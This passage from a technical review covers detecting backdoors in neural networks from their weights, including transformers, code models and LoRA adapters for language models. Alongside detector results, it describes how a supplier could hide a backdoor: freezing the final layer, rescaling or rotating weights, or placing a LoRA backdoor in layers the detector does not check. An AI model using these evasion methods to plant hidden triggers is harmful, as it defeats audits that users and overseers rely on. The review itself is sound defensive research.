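|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-test on row sums | A cutoff | One target; trigger works on every class | 98% / 3.8% (polygons) | 57.8% / 15.5% |
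| Noise inversion | Noise pictures and a cutoff | A shortcut from any picture to the target | AUC 0.99 | 7.3% / 9.1% |
| Channel shuffling | The labelled training set | Trigger uses few channels; targets are a minority | 94.3% / 5.7% | Not included |
| FreeEagle | A cutoff from clean and backdoored networks | Any source and target, but many classes | 65% / 4% | 35.0% / 12.5% |
| HTell | Settings from clean and backdoored networks | One target, or a profile of clean networks | 99.0% / 2.1% | Own benchmark |

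HTell's developers built the benchmark and produced the retest figures, so HTell had the advantage of being tested by the people who designed it. The Q-test and FreeEagle had the same advantage in their own papers, and their results fell when someone else chose the networks. HTell's results would probably fall somewhat under the same conditions.

Even at HTell's published rates, a site that scans many models would get mostly false alarms. If 100 out of 100,000 models had a backdoor, HTell would catch 99 of them and flag about 2,100 clean models, so fewer than one in 20 of its warnings would be correct. Other recent detectors would do much worse. Yu, Yin and colleagues found that the 2025 detector BARBIE caught 87.9% of backdoored networks but flagged 59.1% of clean ones. They suspect that the clean networks, trained from different random starting points, varied too much for BARBIE's measure.

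### What running the network adds

If the head is a single matrix, an auditor can calculate anything random probes would reveal from the weights. HTell's better results there must come from a better statistic and more careful tuning. Running the network helps more when the head has several layers with activation functions between them, because the sums of the last matrix don't capture the layers' combined effect. In the experiment with a backdoored feature extractor, where the head had two hidden layers, HTell detected 119 of the 120 networks.

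Running the network also allows a search. FreeEagle can examine every pair of source and target classes, and noise inversion can produce an image of a possible trigger for a person to inspect. Both searches were slow in the 2026 retest, where FreeEagle took about nine minutes per network and noise inversion about two and a half hours. The Q-test took 0.2 milliseconds and caught more backdoors than either search, and HTell took about 12 milliseconds.

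Probes that start partway through the network are no safer from rescaling than row sums are, because probes with values between 0 and 1 will understate the effect of any feature the supplier has scaled up.

A supplier can also plant a backdoor without changing the head. Yu, Yin and colleagues trained clean networks, froze their heads, and then trained only the earlier layers on poisoned pictures. The backdoors worked slightly better than before, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. HTell's detection rate dropped to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB. No test that reads only the final matrix can catch this attack, because that matrix is the same as a clean network's. Moving the probes back to the last block of feature layers raised detection to 92.1% and 89.3%, but the attackers in this experiment had not prepared for probes there.

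## Why the channel method does not carry over directly to transformers

Zheng and colleagues built CLP for convolutional networks. Language models and many recent image models are transformers, which have no stack of convolutional layers whose channels CLP could rank. Attention, the operation that distinguishes a transformer, also has no Lipschitz constant, so the UCLC's product of norms has no direct counterpart. But CLP drops that product and compares norms only within a layer, which an auditor can also do in a transformer. It is harder to determine whether those norms are related to a trigger.

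### The parts of a transformer

A transformer represents each token as a vector. In BERT and the small version of GPT-2, two older language models, each vector has 768 numbers. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and uses a matrix to turn each patch into a vector. A 224-by-224-pixel picture cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches gives 196 tokens.

The vectors pass through a series of blocks, each of which adds an update to every vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. In most recent designs, a normalisation step rescales the vectors before each part.

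In attention, every token $x_i$ assigns a share $P_{ij}$ to every token $x_j$ and takes a weighted average:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

Training sets the query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and $k$ is the number of rows in $W_Q$. Softmax turns the scores $s_{ij}$ into shares. A layer runs several such heads in parallel (12 in BERT and small GPT-2) and adds their results to the residual stream through an output matrix $W_O$.

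The MLP computes

$$\sum_k \phi(w_k \cdot x + b_k)\, o_k ,$$

where each term is one neuron. The neuron reads the token through its incoming weights $w_k$, applies an activation function $\phi$, and writes a multiple of the vector $o_k$ back to the residual stream. MLP neurons are the closest thing a transformer has to channels.

### Attention can be arbitrarily steep

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant. The proof works with one-dimensional tokens, so a small example is enough to illustrate it.

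Take three tokens with values $0$, $s$ and $-s$, and set all the weights to 1. The first token is zero, so all its scores are zero and it gives each token a share of one third. Its output is the average, which is 0. If we now increase the first token slightly, its score for $s$ rises and its score for $-s$ falls, so its attention moves towards $s$. The output changes faster when the other tokens are further apart. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is the variance of the three values plus the token's share in itself:

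$$\frac{s^2 + s^2 + 0}{3} + \frac{1}{3} = \frac{2s^2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}.$$

This is 67 at $s = 10$ and 6,667 at $s = 100$. With $s = 100$, raising the first token from 0 to 0.01 raises its output from 0 to about 57.5. Since $s$ can be as large as we like, no single number $L$ satisfies the Lipschitz inequality for all inputs. A convolutional filter does have such an $L$, because the most it can amplify a change is the same for every input.

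Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant because each score multiplies one token by another, so the scores change faster when the tokens are larger. Softmax doesn't cause this, since Luo and colleagues give its Lipschitz constant as 1/2. Kim and colleagues show that adding offsets to the queries and keys doesn't help. They also propose a form of attention based on distances, which has a constant for each input length, but standard transformers don't use it.

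### Bounds for inputs of limited size

Attention does have a Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded. Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2020) derived one under suitable assumptions in *A Mathematical Theory of Attention*. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that requiring bounded inputs is a minor restriction in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite.

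Normalisation also keeps attention's inputs bounded inside the network. One common version, RMSNorm, replaces a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers with

$$\gamma \odot \frac{\sqrt{d}\,x}{\|x\|_2},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and training sets the scales $\gamma$. Whatever the input, the result can't be longer than a limit $R$ that depends only on $\gamma$ and $d$. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for $n$ tokens of length at most $R$, the Lipschitz constant of one head is at most

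$$\sqrt{3}\,\|W_V\|_2\,\sqrt{\|A\|_2^2\,R^4(4n+1) + n}, \qquad A = \frac{W_K^\top W_Q}{\sqrt{k}} .$$

For a matrix, $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the spectral norm. When the first term dominates, doubling the size of the tokens quadruples the bound, and quadrupling the number of tokens doubles it. An auditor who fixes the number of tokens can compute this bound from the weights alone.

In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025), Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues derived a bound that also uses the shares $P_{ij}$. The bound is small when a token spreads its attention almost evenly over many tokens or gives nearly all of it to one, and larger when the attention is split mainly between two tokens. The table applies the published bounds to the example with $s = 10$. The top row shows an earlier bound by Hu and colleagues, which grows with the square of the number of tokens.

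| Bound | What it needs besides the weights | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Size of the input, number of tokens | 4,800 |
| Castin and colleagues | Largest token length, number of tokens | 624 |
| Yudin and colleagues, without shares | Largest token length, number of tokens | 348 |
| Yudin and colleagues, with shares | The input and its attention shares | 134 |
| Actual steepness at this input | The input | 67 |

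The bounds that use only the largest token length must cover every input up to that size, so they are higher. On 5,000 ImageNet images, Yudin and colleagues found that their bound that uses the shares was also the tightest for the attention heads of a large vision transformer. But the shares depend on the input, so computing this bound requires running the network.

Castin and colleagues measured how steep attention is in BERT and GPT-2. On real text, the steepness grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, so a text 16 times as long made attention about twice as steep. On inputs they built to be difficult, it grew as $\sqrt{n}$, which matches the bound. In pretrained GPT-2, it sometimes grew even faster, apparently because longer texts also produced larger token vectors.

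They also give a bound that doesn't depend on text length, but it contains the factor $e^{2\|A\|_2R^2}$. In the trained models they checked, $\|A\|_2R^2$ is around 100 or more, so this factor is above $10^{86}$.

Normalisation can also have a large Lipschitz constant, because it stretches short vectors. The vectors $(0.01, 0)$ and $(0, 0.01)$ are about 0.014 apart. RMSNorm with all scales at 1 stretches both to length $\sqrt{2}$, so they end up 2 apart, about 141 times the original distance. Real implementations add a small constant that limits this effect, but a bound for the whole network still has to include the worst case at every normalisation.

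Weight norms can also be a poor guide to how sensitive a trained transformer is. Yudin and colleagues compared two penalties while training a vision transformer on CIFAR-100. The first, from the earlier method Specformer, penalises the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices, and it barely changed the network's average local Lipschitz constant. The second penalises the attention shares, and it reduced the constant considerably. A stronger penalty on the singular values might have had a larger effect.

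### CLP could still rank neurons

A version of CLP may still be possible for transformers. All the neurons in an MLP layer receive the same normalised vector, so an auditor can compare the neurons' norms as CLP compares those of channels.

Normalisation even makes the norm of an MLP neuron easier to interpret. Suppose the auditor merges the scales $\gamma$ of RMSNorm into the neuron's weights. The neuron then reads a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, so

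$$|w_k \cdot x| \le \sqrt{d}\,\|w_k\|_2 .$$

Adding a trigger can therefore change this product by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,\|w_k\|_2$, which is about $55\,\|w_k\|_2$ when $d = 768$. This limit holds for any trigger and does not depend on the earlier layers.

An MLP applies the same weights to each token separately, so it is equivalent to a convolution with a 1-by-1 kernel. For such kernels, CLP's score is exactly the filter's gain, without the errors that come from reshaping larger filters.

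An auditor could run this version in seconds. BERT has 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. If their norms were Gaussian within each layer, a threshold of $u = 3$ would remove about 50 neurons from a clean model. But this version leaves out attention, which has about a third of the weights in a standard block. A backdoor in a language model usually needs attention because the trigger is in one position and the model's output is in another.

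### Changing the weights without changing the model

A supplier can rescale the channels of a ReLU network without changing its output, and attention allows even more freedom. The scores depend on the query and key matrices only through the product $W_K^\top W_Q$. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_Q$ with $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(M^{-1})^\top W_K$ leaves the product unchanged:

$$W_K^\top M^{-1} M W_Q = W_K^\top W_Q .$$

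Suppose $W_Q$ has two rows at right angles, with norms 3 and 1. If $M$ is a rotation by 45 degrees, the new rows are the sum and the difference of the old ones, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Both have a norm of $\sqrt{(9+1)/2} \approx 2.24$, so neither stands out. The value and output matrices allow the same change. Some models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, which limits the choice of $M$ for the query and key matrices.

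The auditor can avoid this problem by measuring each head's products $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $W_O W_V$, which the changes don't affect. But this gives one score per head, and a layer of BERT has only 12 heads. Among 12 scores, a single outlier can be at most $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.3$ standard deviations above the mean, and two equal outliers at most about 2.2. With its threshold set to $u = 3$, CLP could therefore detect one extreme head but not two equally extreme ones, and with $u = 5$ it could detect none.

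A supplier can also rotate the residual stream without changing the model's outputs. Castin and colleagues note that the scales of RMSNorm can be absorbed into the attention matrices that follow, and the same works for the MLP. The rest of RMSNorm only sets the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. The supplier can therefore rotate every vector in the stream and apply the opposite rotation in every matrix that takes the stream as input. This changes what each coordinate represents, so a score for single coordinates means little unless the auditor trusts the supplier. The norms of the MLP neurons' incoming weights stay the same, because rotation doesn't change a vector's length.

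The activation function determines whether a supplier can rescale an MLP neuron without changing the model's output. BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Doubling GELU's input from 1 to 2 raises its output from 0.84 to 1.95, which is more than double, so halving the weights in the next matrix doesn't undo the change. In this respect, the norm of a GELU neuron is more meaningful than the norm of a ReLU channel. Many newer language models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from the token. One of these values usually doesn't pass through an activation function, so a supplier can scale it up and scale the outgoing weights down to match.

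As with ReLU channels, these symmetries matter most when the supplier is the attacker, because an honest developer doesn't use them to hide anything.

### No stored averages to merge

The variances that batch normalisation stores may help CLP, because merging them can enlarge the weights of channels that respond to rare features. Transformers normally use RMSNorm or layer normalisation, which compute their statistics afresh for each token. The model file therefore stores the learned scales and offsets, but not how much each neuron varied during training. An auditor can merge the scales into the next matrix, but this can't reveal that a neuron was rarely active in training.

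If batch normalisation explains part of CLP's success, a transformer with the same backdoor should show weaker outliers. Training the same convolutional network with and without batch normalisation would test whether batch normalisation contributes.

### Trigger words and trigger pixels

CLP looks for channels that amplify a small difference in the input, such as a white square in a corner. Inserting a trigger word need not be a small change, because each token has its own vector. If the token vectors had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, replacing any word with any other would move the input by a distance of $\sqrt{2}$. In the capital-cities model, replacing "Lima" with "Quito" could be as large a change as replacing it with "ledger", so the trigger needs no special amplification.

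Adding the phrase "Quartz ledger:" to a question also makes the input longer. The Lipschitz inequality for attention compares inputs with the same number of tokens, so it doesn't apply directly to a trigger that adds tokens.

A neuron can also learn to detect a trigger without a larger weight norm. Suppose its incoming weights have norm 1 and its input is a normalised vector of 768 numbers. Its response before the activation function is typically about 1 in size when the input points in a random direction, but $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ when the input points the same way as the weights. Training can therefore produce a trigger detector by turning the weights towards the trigger. Convolutional filters can do this too, which may be one reason CLP misses some backdoors in image networks.

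The objection about separate word vectors doesn't apply to image triggers in vision transformers. A small white square in the corner falls within a single 16-pixel patch and changes only one of the 196 token vectors. That vector changes by at most three times the spectral norm of the matrix that turns patches into vectors, so the argument from small changes works much as it does in a convolutional network. The differences in attention and normalisation remain, but a version of CLP is more likely to work here than in a language model.

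### Natural outliers and small changes

Clean transformers also have large outliers. Engineers who compress language models by storing numbers less precisely often have to treat a few coordinates of the residual stream separately, because their values are far larger than the rest and rounding them makes the model work badly. Yudin and colleagues describe a related pattern, the attention sink, in which certain tokens receive an excessive share of attention. A method that deletes whatever looks extreme could damage these ordinary mechanisms.

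Large values in the residual stream don't have to come from MLP neurons with large incoming weights, so it's unclear how many neurons CLP would wrongly delete. An auditor could find out by running CLP on a trusted model with the same architecture and comparing its accuracy before and after.

The opposite problem arises when an attacker adds a backdoor by fine-tuning, which may change a model's weights by only about 0.1% in norm. Suppose an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons whose incoming weight norms average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. These weights have a combined norm of about 55, so a 0.1% change has a norm of about 0.055. Even if the entire change lengthened one average neuron's weight vector, that neuron's norm would rise only to about 1.055, well below the threshold of 1.15 at $u = 3$. A change spread over many neurons would be even harder to detect.

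Subtracting the weights of a trusted base model removes this background, but CLP doesn't use a base model. The calculation also doesn't apply to a backdoor planted during the original training, when the weights change much more.

### Direct tests on transformers

Two studies by the same three researchers looked for signs of backdoors in the weights of transformers that analyse computer code. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2024) tested the signature that Fields and colleagues had found in image classifiers, where the target class has a higher average weight in the final layer. The researchers fine-tuned nine pretrained models, including versions of CodeBERT and CodeT5, to judge either whether a piece of code was vulnerable or whether two pieces did the same thing. They poisoned 2% to 5% of the training data, using renamed variables or lines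 of code that had no effect as triggers.

Hussain and colleagues plotted the final-layer weights for each class and found no shift towards the target class in any of the models. They then froze the pretrained weights of some models and trained only the classifier. With renamed variables as the trigger, the backdoors still had attack success rates above 60%, but the expected shift didn't appear. This result is harder to explain away, because training could store the backdoor only in the classifier.

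The models that compared two pieces of code give better evidence because they were about 97% accurate and had ASRs of at least 97%. The vulnerability models were only 60% to 64% accurate, and some had ASRs of about 43% with the inactive code as the trigger. If a model often classifies vulnerable code as safe even without the trigger, an ASR of 43% may not mean that it has a working backdoor.

Hussain and colleagues suggest that larger models spread a backdoor over more weights, or that code triggers need smaller changes than image triggers. There is also a simpler possible reason. The signature depends on features that are never negative, and a transformer's features usually can be. If a classifier reads the output of layer normalisation directly, and the learned scales are 1 and the offsets 0, the features $z_j$ of every input add up to zero. A training step then changes the sum of a class's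 weights by

$$\eta\,(y_i - \hat y_i)\sum_j z_j = 0 ,$$

so the average weight can't reveal the target class, however strong the backdoor is. Learned scales and additional layers break this exact cancellation, but they don't give the target class any general reason to have a higher average.

Although one final-layer test failed, another that uses a different statistic might work. HTell's Gaussian probes, which respond to the norm of a class's weights instead of their sum, did well on a benchmark that included a vision transformer.

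In *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Embeddings* (2024), Hussain, Rabin and Alipour compared the attention weights of one clean and one poisoned version each of CodeBERT and CodeT5. Both backdoors had attack success rates above 98%, but the distributions of the query, key and value weights looked almost the same in the clean and poisoned versions.

They also subtracted the pretrained weights from each model's weights. In the last layer of CodeBERT's encoder, the poisoned model had slightly fewer weights close to their pretrained values than the clean model did, while in CodeT5 the poisoned model had more. With only one clean and one poisoned model for each architecture, these differences could come from ordinary variation between training runs.

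Plots of all the weights in a matrix are also a weak test for the kind of outlier CLP looks for. Each of these matrices is 768 by 768, so one row holds about 0.13% of the weights, and a row with an unusually large norm could be hard to see in the plot. Neither study ranked the norms of individual rows or MLP neurons.

*BadCLIP* (2023) tested CLP itself on a backdoored version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP uses a transformer for text and, depending on the version, a transformer or a convolutional network for pictures. CLP couldn't remove the backdoor while keeping accuracy high at any of the tested values of the threshold $u$. But the attack uses prompt learning, which usually trains a few added input vectors and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. If the backdoor lies mainly in those vectors, pruning the model would be a poor way to remove it with any architecture.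 So we can't tell from this test how much of CLP's failure was due to the transformer and how much to the attack.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) learns what to prune by optimising masks instead of using norms. In a vision transformer trained on traffic signs, it masks coordinates of the token vectors in each block, based on the hypothesis that a backdoor uses particular coordinates. The paper presents this as a preliminary test against three attacks. It leaves open which parts of a transformer are best to prune and suggests the query, key and value matrices as other candidates.

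These tests don't include the closest equivalent of CLP, which would rank the MLP neurons in each layer by their incoming norms and delete the outliers. The case against using CLP on transformers is therefore based mainly on argument rather than experiment. Trying this equivalent on a vision transformer trained on images with a patch trigger would be a good first test, especially if the same number of neurons were also deleted at random from each layer for comparison.

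## Detectors trained on collections of clean and backdoored models

CLP and the Q-test each depend on a theory of how a backdoor changes weights. An auditor without such a theory can collect many networks, label each one clean or backdoored, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their weights.

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested a premise like CLP's, that a backdoored network's weights should be larger overall than a clean one's. They computed the Frobenius norm of each tensor in ResNets from a TrojAI contest. A tensor is a block of weights, such as all the filters of a layer, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The average norms of clean and backdoored networks overlapped so much that they distinguished the two groups no better than chance. They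 then gave each tensor's norm as a separate input to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It classified 64% of unseen networks correctly, so the norms did contain some evidence of poisoning, but in a combination that nobody had predicted.

The drawback is that building the collection takes a lot of compute. An auditor can't assemble one from public repositories, because nobody knows which models there have backdoors. Instead, someone has to train every model and deliberately plant backdoors in some of them. The models usually have to share an architecture so that their weights can be compared. This is practical for small image networks and for add-ons to language models that take little compute to train, but not for large language models, because it would mean training hundreds of them from scratch.

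The approach also assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones. A trained classifier should do well on new models made in the same way as those in the collection, but it may well fail if an attacker uses a different kind of trigger or training recipe.

### A linear classifier on the weights

Huster and colleagues write all of a network's weights as one long list, so that each network is a point in a space with millions of dimensions. They then look for a flat boundary with the clean networks on one side and the backdoored ones on the other. The classifier is logistic regression, which turns a list of features $x$ into a probability that the network is backdoored:

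$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \cdot x + c)}} .$$

Training sets the coefficients $a$ and the offset $c$. Most of the method consists of preparing $x$.

The method first chooses which tensors to use. A language model may have 20 million weights in its table of token vectors and only 64 in a normalisation layer, yet those 64 may be more informative. Huster and colleagues therefore train a separate classifier on each tensor, test it on models held back from training, and keep the 25 tensors whose classifiers do best. Within these, they measure how well each weight separates clean from backdoored models and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5.

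Choosing 1,000 weights from millions is risky if the collection is small. Suppose 10 million weights contain no information about backdoors, and the collection has 25 clean and 25 backdoored models. The best 1,000 weights would each have an AUC of at least about 0.82, or at most about 0.18, by chance. With 125 models of each kind, those limits would be about 0.64 and 0.36. Weights that do contain information have to stand out from these chance results, which may be why the method generally needs about 50 training models to work well. TrojAI's scores come from models that the classifier never saw, so this kind of luck can't inflate them.

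The weights also have to be comparable between models. Most of the TrojAI image and language models began as copies of a public pretrained network, and fine-tuning moved their weights a little. Huster and colleagues subtract the pretrained weights, leaving only the change, and then divide each tensor by its standard deviation. Subtraction alone shifts every model by the same amount, so it doesn't affect whether a flat boundary exists, but it does affect the division. If the original weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and fine-tuning changes them by about 0.0001, the standard deviation of the full tensor is nearly the same for every model. The standard deviation of the change measures how far each model moved, so dividing by it puts lightly and heavily trained models on the same scale. On TrojAI's question-answering models, AUC was 0.97 with subtraction and 0.90 without.

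Networks trained from random starting weights are harder to compare, because the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. A layer of 64 channels has about $10^{89}$ equivalent orders, and two training runs will almost never arrive at the same one. Huster and colleagues tried several ways of aligning the neurons, but none was reliably better than sorting each tensor's weights from smallest to largest. For example, the weights $(0.3, -0.1, 0.9, 0.2)$ become $(-0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9)$ regardless of the order of the neurons. The classifier then receives each tensor's weights by rank, including the smallest, median and largest, without their original positions.

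The table shows the effect on AUC. The first four rows come from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest with 250 labelled models for each task and backdoors designed to evade detection.

| Network and task | Starting weights | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer convolutional network, MNIST digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
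| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, GTSRB | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, street scenes (TrojAI) | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, street scenes (TrojAI) | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, street scenes (TrojAI) | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting improves detection for most of the networks with random starting weights but worsens it for the pretrained ones, whose neurons are already in matching positions. TrojAI's leaderboard gives the sorted version an AUC of 0.99 on the same street-scene round, and Huster and colleagues don't explain the difference. The score of 0.90 for the vision transformer shows that backdoors can leave detectable traces in a transformer's weights, even though CLP can't be applied to transformers directly.

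Sorting the weights does not protect against a supplier who rescales channels to hide a backdoor. Multiplying one channel's weights by a constant changes the sorted values, and dividing the whole tensor by its standard deviation does not undo the change.

### The TrojAI contests

In each TrojAI round, the organisers gave research teams labelled models, then tested the teams' detectors on other models that the teams could not see. Reese and colleagues describe the detector built by a team from the research institute ICSI. It computes summary statistics for each layer or channel, including the mean, extremes, skewness, several norms and the singular values, and trains a random forest or similar classifier on them. Unlike the linear classifier, the detector never uses an individual weight as a feature, and most of its statistics don't depend on the order of the neurons.

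The table gives AUCs for both methods. The last column shows the best competing score that Huster and colleagues found on the leaderboard, and a dash means the source gives no score.

| Round | Task | Linear classifier | ICSI's weight statistics | Best competitor of the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
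| 12 | Malware detection | – | 0.99 | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection | – | 0.99 | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | – | 0.72 | – |

These are strong results for methods that never run the suspect model, especially because Huster and colleagues used the same procedure in every round, while their competitors generally tailored theirs to each round. ICSI's detector usually processed a round in less than an hour, but round 13 took 34 hours because the detector had to compute singular values for very many tensors.

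Round 13 also used test models with different triggers and a different distribution from the training models. The linear classifier did barely better than chance. The only method with an AUC above 0.8 used trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. This is the clearest evidence in the TrojAI results that a trained weight classifier can fail when an attack differs from those in its training data.

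AUC measures how well a detector ranks models, but an auditor with a single suspect model needs a probability or a cutoff. TrojAI also scored the detectors' probabilities by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. Answering "50%" for every model gives a cross-entropy of 0.69. In round 16, the linear classifier had an AUC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than answering "50%" every time. In round 13, its cross-entropy was 1.14, which is much worse. The programme later made AUC its main measure, partly to avoid penalising badly calibrated probabilities.

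Small collections are a problem too. Round 9 had 210 labelled language models, but they were divided among nine combinations of task and architecture, which left about 23 for each classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. When Huster and colleagues added the models from the test set, which was three times as large, to the training data, every classifier reached an AUC of at least 0.6 on another set of unseen models. The average was 0.77, still much lower than in most other rounds.

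Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when a labelled reference set is available. It performs much worse on large, complex architectures, where the trace of the backdoor becomes statistically insignificant. They describe trigger inversion as arguably the programme's most successful approach, particularly as the models grew, though it takes far more computation. They consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's largest language models.

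They attribute the decline to spare capacity. A small network that needs all its weights for its main task has little room for a backdoor, so the attacker has to make large changes. In an oversized network, many small changes can add up to the same effect. Huster and colleagues saw something similar in round 9, where they found backdoors in question-answering models easier to detect when the model was DistilBERT or Electra than when it was the larger RoBERTa. They suggest giving a model no more capacity than its task needs, so that tampering shows up more clearly.

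Other factors weaken the evidence for this explanation. ICSI's detector got worse as model size increased, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed, but size itself may account for only part of the decline. Reese and colleagues point out that a larger model also yields more features, so the classifier needs more training examples to avoid overfitting. The architectures also differed, and backdoors may be easier to detect in ResNets than in VGG networks.

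### Matrix factorisation and clean-only training

*Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (Hossain and Oates, 2022) describes a detector that compresses each layer's weights to 2,000 numbers by random projection, rather than using the weights individually. It then reduces the layers to a few combinations that preserve 90% of the variation. Independent vector analysis, a technique also used to compare brain scans, factorises all the networks together into hidden components, using the statistical links between networks. A random forest then uses the result to classify each network as clean or backdoored.

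Hossain and Oates trained 450 small networks on MNIST, half of them with a backdoor, and tested the detector on 50, where it had an AUC of 0.91. A competing method that also learns from labelled models had an AUC of 0.85, but the published error margins overlap. On 144 object detectors from TrojAI, the detector's AUC was 0.89. These seem to be the models from round 10, on which the linear classifier later reached 0.96.

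The MNIST result is weak evidence about backdoors in general, because every backdoored network had the same backdoor. A white 4-by-4-pixel square in the lower right corner made the network classify a 0 as a 9. The random forest only had to distinguish networks with this backdoor from clean ones.

*An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (Unnervik and Marcel, 2022) avoids this problem by training the detector on clean networks only. The backdoors in the paper make a face-recognition network identify one person as another when the picture contains a digitally added trigger, such as a flower or a checkerboard. The detector learns how weights vary between clean networks and flags any network whose weights fall outside this range.

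They fine-tuned 30 clean networks from the same pretrained model, using different random seeds, and fitted the detector to 18 of them. The detector treats each row of one late layer, and separately each column, as a point in space. It reduces the number of dimensions, then fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clouds, to the points from the clean networks. A suspect network's score is the product of the probabilities of all its points under this mixture. The best-fitting mixture had as many clouds as the layer has rows or columns, which suggests that each row or column ends up in nearly the same place in every run. This is probably because all the runs started from the same pretrained weights.

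The detector perfectly separated the other 12 clean networks from 22 backdoored ones with varying triggers, trigger positions and pairs of faces. Unnervik and Marcel report only AUC, so the test doesn't show how often a cutoff chosen from clean networks alone would raise a false alarm. An auditor needs the clean training data and enough computing power to train a set of reference networks. A company that outsourced its training could do this, but someone who downloaded a stranger's model usually couldn't.

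An anomaly detector can be built without knowing attackers' methods, but it will flag any unusual model. An honest supplier's model might also fall outside the normal range if the supplier trained it for twice as long or on slightly different pictures.

### Low-rank adapters

Trained detectors suit low-rank adapters (LoRAs) better than they suit whole language models. An adapter leaves a base model's weight matrix $W$ alone and adds a product of two thin matrices,

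$$\Delta W = BA .$$

A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix stores only 131,072 numbers, compared with the matrix's 16.8 million weights, so researchers can train hundreds of adapters. The adapter is already the difference from a known base model, so an auditor doesn't need to subtract the base weights. The supplier can change $B$ and $A$ without changing their product, $\Delta W$, as with the query and key matrices in attention, so a detector should work from $\Delta W$.

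Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarise an adapter in 20 numbers. They take the updates to the query, key, value and output matrices in one late layer and compute five quantities for each. If $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$ are the singular values of $\Delta W$, the five are:

- the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$
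- the Frobenius norm of $\Delta W$
- the concentration $E = \sigma_1 / \sum_j \sigma_j$
- the entropy $H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j$, where $\pi_j$ is the share of $\sigma_j$ in the sum of the singular values
- the kurtosis of the entries of $\Delta W$, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

An update with singular values 8, 1 and 1 has a concentration of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64. With three equal values, the concentration would be 0.33 and the entropy 1.10. The idea is that training on a rule as simple as "if you see this trigger, write this word" puts much of the update into one direction.

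For each of three base models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B), Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained 400 benign adapters on eight datasets, covering tasks such as arithmetic, coding and question answering. They also trained 100 poisoned adapters, half with the rare token "cf" as the trigger and half with the phrase "Important update:", poisoning between 1% and 5% of the training examples. They then trained a logistic regression on these 500 adapters and tested it on another 50 benign and 50 poisoned ones. It classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each base model.

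The detector raised no false alarms on 50 benign adapters, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%. The test adapters came from the same pipeline as the training set and used the same two triggers. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector. They suggest that an attacker who did could spread the update over more directions or more matrices.

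The choice of layer is another limitation. The adapters seem to have changed attention only in layer 21, which is also the layer the detector uses. The two groups were much harder to separate in layers 3 and 9. An attacker who knew this could put the backdoor in an early layer, or in the MLPs, which the detector doesn't check.

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, use many more adapters and let the classifier learn its own features. They built a collection of 13,300 adapters that vary in base model, task, trigger and adapter type. Their detector stacks the updates to every layer's query and value matrices, about 1.07 billion numbers for Llama-2-7B. A convolutional layer shrinks this stack, and a small neural network classifies the result.

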